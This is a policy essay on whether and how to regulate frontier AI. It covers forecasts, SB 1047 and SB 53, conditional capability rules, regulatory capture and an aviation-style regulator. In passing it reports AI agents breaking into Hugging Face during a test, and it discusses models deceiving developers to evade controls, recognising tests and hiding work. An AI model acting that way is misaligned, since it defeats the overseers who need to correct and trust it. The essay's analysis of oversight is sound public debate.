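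Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up, but Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think spending and other inputs explain much of it. Outsiders would need the removed evidence to settle which is right.

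People who follow AI closely have both overestimated and underestimated its progress. Naam notes that the original AI 2027 scenario, a widely read story about AI escaping control, overestimated the length of real tasks that AI could do by more than a hundredfold. But Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the July attack, had expected a speed-up this year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a similar underestimate, a guess that the longest time horizon, at 50 per cent success, would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by February.

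### The spread of forecasts

After METR's visit to Anthropic, several forecasters became much more alarmed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 project, now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, in which AI improves its successors faster and faster. Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, sees a "reasonable chance" that a disaster within six months will kill very many people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes both, and adds that most people who share their fears still think the extreme risks are a few years away. Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, is very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months (Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*). Meta's current head of AI expects superintelligence in a little over a year, according to CafeF, while LeCun, its former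 chief scientist, thinks the company is using the wrong kind of machine.

The slow forecasts are decades longer. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answers gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and an even chance by 2047. That survey is old for this field, and its even-chance date was already 13 years earlier than the one in the group's 2022 survey. LeCun said in his April lecture that "at the very best" people might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path, according to *Yann LeCun Declares LLMs a 'Dead End' for Human-Level AI*. Michael Jordan doesn't give a date, because he thinks the whole idea is science fiction.

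We can judge whether to wait without choosing among these forecasts. If the fast forecasts have only a 10 per cent chance of being right, and safety work would take ten years, then waiting carries a one in ten chance of being years too late to prevent irrecoverable harm. The 10 per cent needs some evidence behind it, because the same reasoning would once have supported work on grey goo. In AI, researchers already have systems they can test, and the dispute is over how capable such systems will become.

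### Is human level the right threshold?

LeCun expects AI to reach the level of a cat before it reaches the level of a person. This assumes that a machine's abilities will develop together, roughly as they do in animals, but they haven't. AI agents have broken into Hugging Face, which no cat could do, yet those same agents would be unable to function in a kitchen.

A system's danger depends on particular abilities, such as hacking, deceiving people, helping to make a pathogen or doing AI research. In January 2024 LeCun told TIME that, according to a RAND study, LLMs did not make it easier to plan a biological attack, though future systems were "a different story". Sixteen months later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, because it could no longer rule out that the model would give real help to people with basic technical training who wanted a biological weapon. This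 was a precaution, and nobody had shown that the model would have made the difference in an attack, but systems that called for such precautions had arrived before any machine was as intelligent as a cat.

LeCun can answer that none of this amounts to extinction, and his point about robots supports him. An AI that can't repair a power station or make its own chips needs people to keep it running, so it would have reason to keep them alive. That gives some protection against extinction but much less against losing control of AI. The hidden operation that Cotra fears inside an AI company would require programming, deception and knowledge of computer security, but no physical skills. If the worry is about failures that nobody can correct, safety work should be ready before AI has those abilities, even if it still can't do physical work.

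In June 2026 Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked LeCun what observation would change his mind. LeCun does not appear to have answered in public. His other remarks suggest he might believe human-level AI was close if he saw a robot do jobs it had never trained for, or a car learn to drive in the hours a teenager needs. Neither would show whether such a machine would let people correct it. Both would also come late. If companies adopted the new design as fast as they adopted neural networks for speech, engineers would have about 18 months to make it safe. LeCun would give a more useful answer if he named something that could happen sooner, such as an agent hiding its work from its developer for weeks, and said what he would want people to do about it.

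## Is it too early to regulate for catastrophe?

Whether it is too early to regulate AI depends on the kind of regulation. LeCun once compared regulating the leading AI models to regulating jet airliners in 1925. International law already required airworthiness certificates that year, and engineers still went on to invent the jet engine. His other comparison was to a ban on turbojets in 1920, which might well have prevented that invention.

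| Measure | What it involves | What lawmakers need to know first | Cost if the danger never comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Companies publish safety plans and test results | Which companies to cover | Staff time |
| Incident reporting | Companies tell officials about serious failures | What counts as serious | Staff time and embarrassment |
| Outside audits | Independent experts check what companies do | What to check, and who is competent to check it | Fees, delay, some risk of leaks |
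| Licensing | Companies need approval to train or release a model | What makes a model safe enough | Slower products, fewer newcomers |
| Limits on research | Some training or publication becomes illegal | Which research leads to danger | Lost knowledge, including knowledge about safety |
| Ban | Nobody may build superintelligence | How to recognise one before it exists | Everything the machine would have done for people |

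The lack of a design for safe superintelligence is a weak objection to disclosure, because a company can publish its test results without one. It is a much stronger objection to licensing, because an official who has to approve a model needs a standard to judge it by. But the easiest measures also protect the least, since a company could disclose everything and still cause a disaster.

Members of Congress have proposed most of the measures in the table. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend AI development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a way to shut down their advanced systems. The ban proposed by Sanders and Casar goes furthest. According to Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, it would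 create a cabinet-level agency, and violators would face up to 20 years in prison. Prison terms could easily be premature even if incident reports are not.

### The dispute over SB 1047

California came close to passing a fairly strong law in 2024. Senate Bill 1047, by the state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, be able to shut down every copy they controlled, and take reasonable care to avoid critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The state could have sued developers who didn't comply.

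LeCun and Ng both opposed it. LeCun repeated his view that governments should regulate products and not the technology, and wrote that nobody would develop technology if they were liable for every bad use of it. Ng gave the example of an electric motor, which can go in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He thought it made no sense to ask whether the motor was safe before anyone had decided what to use it for.

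Jet engines are a difficult case for this argument. The FAA certifies an engine separately from the aircraft, because a bursting engine disk is dangerous on any aircraft. Ng could point out that an LLM has thousands of uses, which makes a standard for it harder to write than one for a jet engine. But some dangers, such as skill at breaking into computers, are present in the model whatever it is used for. A law that covered only uses would not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they had no customers.

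Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic said after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed at the largest models could give people false confidence, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He wanted rules based on evidence, but he also said California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

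Less than four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model of the time. The usual estimate of the calculations needed to train a model is six for each parameter for each token. DeepSeek built R1 on a model that used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is about a thirtieth of the bill's threshold. Nobody showed that R1 could cause a catastrophe, so the threshold would not have excluded a model known to be dangerous. But Newsom was right that the size of a training run is a poor measure of what a model can do, and a law based on it would have needed frequent revision.

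### The case for waiting

Amodei makes much the same argument about those years in his June essay on policy. He writes that Anthropic expected AI to become dangerous but did not know what form the danger would take or how to test for it, so it supported disclosure laws, hoping that what companies revealed would help lawmakers write better rules later. Lawfare makes a related complaint that many state and federal bills treat AI as a fixed technology and define it in ways that may not fit the next generation of models.

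In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor challenge the probabilities that people use to justify strong measures. They consider three ways of estimating a risk. The first is to count similar past events, as insurers do, but AI has never caused an extinction. The second is to calculate the risk from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroid strikes, but nobody has such a theory for AI. The third is personal judgement, and people's judgements vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster (somebody with an excellent record of prediction) gave 0.38 per cent.

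A forecaster's good record does not help much here, because it comes from questions about more ordinary events. Suppose a forecaster assigns a 1 per cent probability to events whose true probability is 1 in 10,000. By the 3/T rule for engine tests, we would need to see about 300 such events not happen before we could say with 95 per cent confidence that 1 per cent was too high, and there are not 300 comparable questions about existential catastrophe.

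This is a good reason not to base a law on the difference between 0.38 and 3 per cent, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero. It counts equally against LeCun's claim that AI is less likely to kill us than an asteroid. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should prefer policies that would do some good even if the risk of extinction were negligible. Disclosure and incident reporting easily meet that criterion, but a ban on superintelligence does not.

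### Who gains from the rules?

LeCun also thinks the companies asking for regulation want it for the wrong reasons. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reports him saying at the start of October that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* quotes him writing more bluntly on 22 November that Amodei had been exaggerating dangers since 2019 "so that open models would be made illegal" and Amodei would stay in control.

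Amodei replied to this kind of accusation in July, saying that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and calling those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He has also said repeatedly that rules should spare smaller companies. But he told the Senate in 2023 that once a developer releases a model openly, it can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model. A rule that required developers to be able to do these things would in effect ban open release of the models it covered.

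David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, accepts that loss of control is a legitimate worry but thinks Anthropic exaggerates it. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling the proposed regulator a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expects approvals to take years, as they do for aircraft and drugs, and the process to become "pure regulatory capture". President Trump has argued that strong regulation would instead drive the industry's leaders "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Either is possible, but the same rule can't both protect the leading companies from competition and bankrupt them.

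Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* reports that Joe Lonsdale thinks the rules Anthropic wants could leave a few companies in control of both the market and public policy. He has invested in Anthropic and says he is proud of it, and his warning carries more weight because it goes against his financial interest.

Aviation has its own example of regulatory capture. From 1938, the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled American airlines' routes and fares. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) points out that in 40 years the board never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline). Congress took away its power over routes and fares in 1978 but kept the FAA's safety rules, and flying kept getting safer. The board had kept out competitors by deciding whether the public needed another airline. An AI regulator that judged only whether a model was safe would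 have less opportunity to protect incumbents, although a very expensive safety test could have the same effect.

Economists measured that effect in another industry after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) that the law drove about a third of the apps out of Google's store and halved the number of new ones entering it. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites responded by using 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers, and that the supplier market became 17 per cent more concentrated, with Google gaining share.

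However, the GDPR covers companies of almost every size, and the main AI proposals do not. amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* sets out the tiers in the FRONTIER Act. Large developers would publish a safety framework and have annual audits of whether they followed it. Only the very largest would also need a licensed assessor to judge whether the framework was good enough. To be in that top tier, a company must have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years, which excludes small start-ups.

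The remaining concern in the commentary is a shortage of assessors. If only three firms were qualified to inspect bridges and each appointment took nine months, the delay could stop bridge construction as effectively as a ban. Under the bill, Congress's auditors would check every year for such a shortage.

So LeCun's charge is fairly weak against disclosure laws that bind only the richest developers, but strong against rules that an open-weight developer could not obey however much it spent. Either way, the charge is not evidence about whether the danger is real. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026), Noah takes the sensible position that AI should be regulated but that the design of the rules should not be left to Anthropic and OpenAI.

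### The case against waiting

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology when it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the technology is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the car. An early British commission thought the worst effect of cars would be the dust they raised from unsurfaced roads. By the time people understood the damage from exhaust fumes and congestion, they had built their cities around cars.

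Because people can't foresee the harm a technology will do, Collingridge wanted them to choose technologies, and ways of introducing them, that keep mistakes quick and easy to correct. He did not conclude that governments should regulate early or late. LeCun also relies on correction, but he largely takes the ability to correct things for granted, while Collingridge asks people to protect it. On Collingridge's view, releasing the parameters of a very capable model is risky because nobody can reverse it.

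The first full International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, described a similar "evidence dilemma". If governments act on thin evidence, their rules may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may leave people unprepared for a danger that arrives quickly, or even be too late to do anything.

Waiting to regulate is less attractive if evidence won't accumulate by itself, as Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). AI companies hold most of the relevant information and choose what to publish. Researchers study the harms that are easiest to measure, and many researchers depend on the industry for money or access. Tobacco companies called for more research for decades while keeping their own findings to themselves. The paper therefore proposes that governments begin with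 rules that produce evidence by requiring companies to register their models, document their risks and let outsiders examine them.

Events in 2026 support this. Reuters, not OpenAI, revealed the hijacking of the German wiki forum, and Anthropic kept most of the best evidence out of METR's published assessment. Both companies may have had good reasons, but outsiders who want evidence have to wait for the companies to release it.

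After his veto, Newsom asked for advice from a group of experts whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) said that evidence includes sound predictions as well as observed harm, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. The example assumes that predictions about superintelligence can be as sound, which is in dispute because nobody has a comparable theory of it. But the group's recommendations did not depend on that assumption. The group proposed more disclosure, protection for whistleblowers, outside assessment and a system for reporting incidents, all of which would help to show whether the predictions are right.

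Governments that put off regulating AI may still intervene before they understand it. In June 2026, according to Miotti, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models, and Anthropic had to switch both off. Officials had no AI safety law to apply, so they used one written for a different purpose. A frightened, unprepared government will probably do something similar again.

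Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, recommends that Congress require independent reviewers inside AI companies right away. She also recommends a bipartisan commission to work more slowly on the harder questions, like the one Congress created after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

### Rules that bind only when a capability appears

A conditional rule applies only to models that can do something dangerous. For example, if a model can give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, a law could require its developer to protect the parameters from theft and set up safeguards that block such requests before releasing it. The companies' own policies already work roughly this way.

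Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year, the test for the capability that calls for it costs $5 million, and the capability has a 10 per cent chance of appearing. A rule that always requires the safeguard costs $100 million. A conditional rule, which requires it only if the test finds the capability, costs $15 million on average, made up of $5 million for the test and a tenth of the $100 million. These figures are invented, but they show why somebody who doubts the danger should mind a conditional rule much less. LeCun could agree to strict rules for a machine that he thinks nobody will build for decades, since until then they would cost little more than the testing.

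Conditional rules help less with the problem of ignorance, because lawmakers still have to decide now which capabilities matter and which safeguards will work. They have a fairly good idea of this for biological weapons, but for loss of control they would have to choose a safeguard that nobody has shown to work on a model much cleverer than today's.

The test also has to detect the capability. If it misses one dangerous model in five, the rule protects people only four times in five, and misses may be more common with models that can recognise tests. Test results are also often unclear. Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out a danger, but a less cautious or less wealthy company might have read the same results differently. A conditional rule therefore has to specify what happens when the results are unclear.

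Finally, a rule triggered by test results works only if testing comes before the harm. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, so such a rule would have applied too late. Developers need some precautions, such as a properly sealed sandbox, before they know what a model can do.

With these additions, conditional rules are a good answer to the objection that it is too early to regulate. They work better as laws than as promises, because companies loosened their own policies partly out of fear that rivals would not follow the same rules. A law would remove that excuse only for rivals in the same country.

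### What the law now requires

California replaced SB 1047 with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Amodei groups these two with SB 315, which Illinois passed in early 2026, as transparency laws. The EU's AI Act goes further.

| | Who must comply | Main duties | Can officials stop a model? | Largest fine |
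|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and test summaries; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same developers | Publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
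| EU, AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", normally those trained with over 10²⁵ calculations | Test the model, reduce its risks, secure it, report serious incidents | Yes | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | No | None |

None of the American measures in the table sets a required level of safety for models. Under SB 53, a developer writes its own framework and must then follow it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards promised in its framework. OpenAI denied this, saying the promise covered only models that could also work alone for long periods. SB 53 turned what would have been a dispute about OpenAI's good faith into one about whether it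 broke the law. But a developer can also comply with the law by promising less in its framework.

SB 53 is also the best recent example for advocates of waiting. As passed in 2025, it requires companies to report a loss of control if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only under another clause, which covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls. That clause excludes tests designed to bring out such behaviour and requires a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Within a year, the law had at least partly failed to cover the most important loss of control so far. However, California can fix this by changing a definition, which is much quicker than building a reporting system after a disaster.

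The direct costs look small. For a company just above SB 53's revenue threshold, the largest fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, and the main work is to write down what a careful developer should already be doing. Eleven months is too short to tell whether the law has prevented any harm.

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) reports that Amodei thinks self-policing is not enough because, as in aviation and medicine, one careless company can endanger the public even if most are careful.

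Congress has passed nothing comparable, but this may change. In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, published a plan for federal standards, continuous testing, independent audits before release and incident reports (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). According to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), the Democrats then won both houses of Congress and will take control in January. To pass a law, they would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

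The states' role is also in dispute. The FRONTIER Act would override some state laws, whereas Amodei wants federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed.

### What an aviation-style regulator would need

Amodei, Cantwell and others want something like the FAA for AI. The FAA can do its job because it has published standards, tests that engineers trust, expert inspectors and the power to ground aircraft, and because a separate agency investigates accidents. An AI regulator would start with very few of these advantages.

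The biggest gap in AI regulation is the lack of a safety standard. The FAA can tell an engine maker how long the casing must contain a broken blade, but no government has decided what probability of losing control of an AI system is acceptable. Aerospace engineers also link each requirement to the parts that meet it, and check how each part could fail. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) recommended both practices to AI companies, but noted that a model's parameters are hard to interpret, let alone connect to a requirement. A regulator could start with standards for what engineers do understand, such as sandboxes, monitoring and protection against theft.

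Inspectors would also need much deeper access than they have had. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance. At level 1, the highest level normally reached when the paper was written, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 4, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon, and say that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. The embedded evaluators who have since started work at Anthropic are an improvement, but the company decides how much of their evidence the public sees.

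Certifying each AI model the way aircraft are certified would also be too slow. The FAA usually takes five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft, while AI companies replace their models every few months. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest auditing the whole company, with new checks whenever something important changes. An official who has approved a company's sandboxes, monitoring and management then does not have to start again with every model. Airlines similarly need a certificate to operate, in addition to the certificates for their aircraft.

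A regulator with enough staff can avoid Sacks's queue. Suppose five leading developers each release six models a year, and each model takes a team six weeks to assess. That makes 180 weeks of work, which four teams could do in a year. Two teams would finish only about 16 of the 30 models, and the queue would grow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies this dependence on staffing as a weakness in a proposed federal framework. The framework would require a government test before release, but the testers could not block a model, and a developer could go ahead if they missed their deadline. The strength of such a rule therefore depends on the agency's budget. The institute also suggests that, with about five companies to cover, a government team might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

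A delay matters more for competition with China if it holds up work on the next model. A company can keep working on its next model during a six-week review before release, so these reviews don't add up to a growing delay. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a model can help to build its successor would recur with every generation. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his estimate that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If each wait set American developers back a full two months, three generations would use up a six-month lead. The real loss would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working in the meantime. Still, the wait is the part of his plan that most needs an agreement with China. AI has no equivalent of the certificates, recognised by nearly every country, under which airliners fly abroad.

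A regulator with the power to stop a model could also abuse that power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains in the same article that Amodei has thought a lot about controlling AI and not at all about controlling the officials who would regulate it. Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, would give the job to about five people whom the president could not easily dismiss. But he thinks the Supreme Court would probably not allow this, and suggests that the president could publicly promise to leave them alone. That would be weak protection. Private assessors would have a conflict of interest if the companies they judge also pay them, as with the 737 MAX.

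Investigation is the part of aviation's system that an AI regulator could copy soonest. In the United States, a separate board finds the causes of air accidents, so that the FAA does not have to judge its own approvals. Since 1976 NASA has also run a confidential service where pilots can report their mistakes. The FAA generally does not penalise pilots for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Neither arrangement depends on knowing how to design a safe aircraft. In 1926, before anyone had built a jet engine, Congress first told officials to investigate air accidents and publish the causes.
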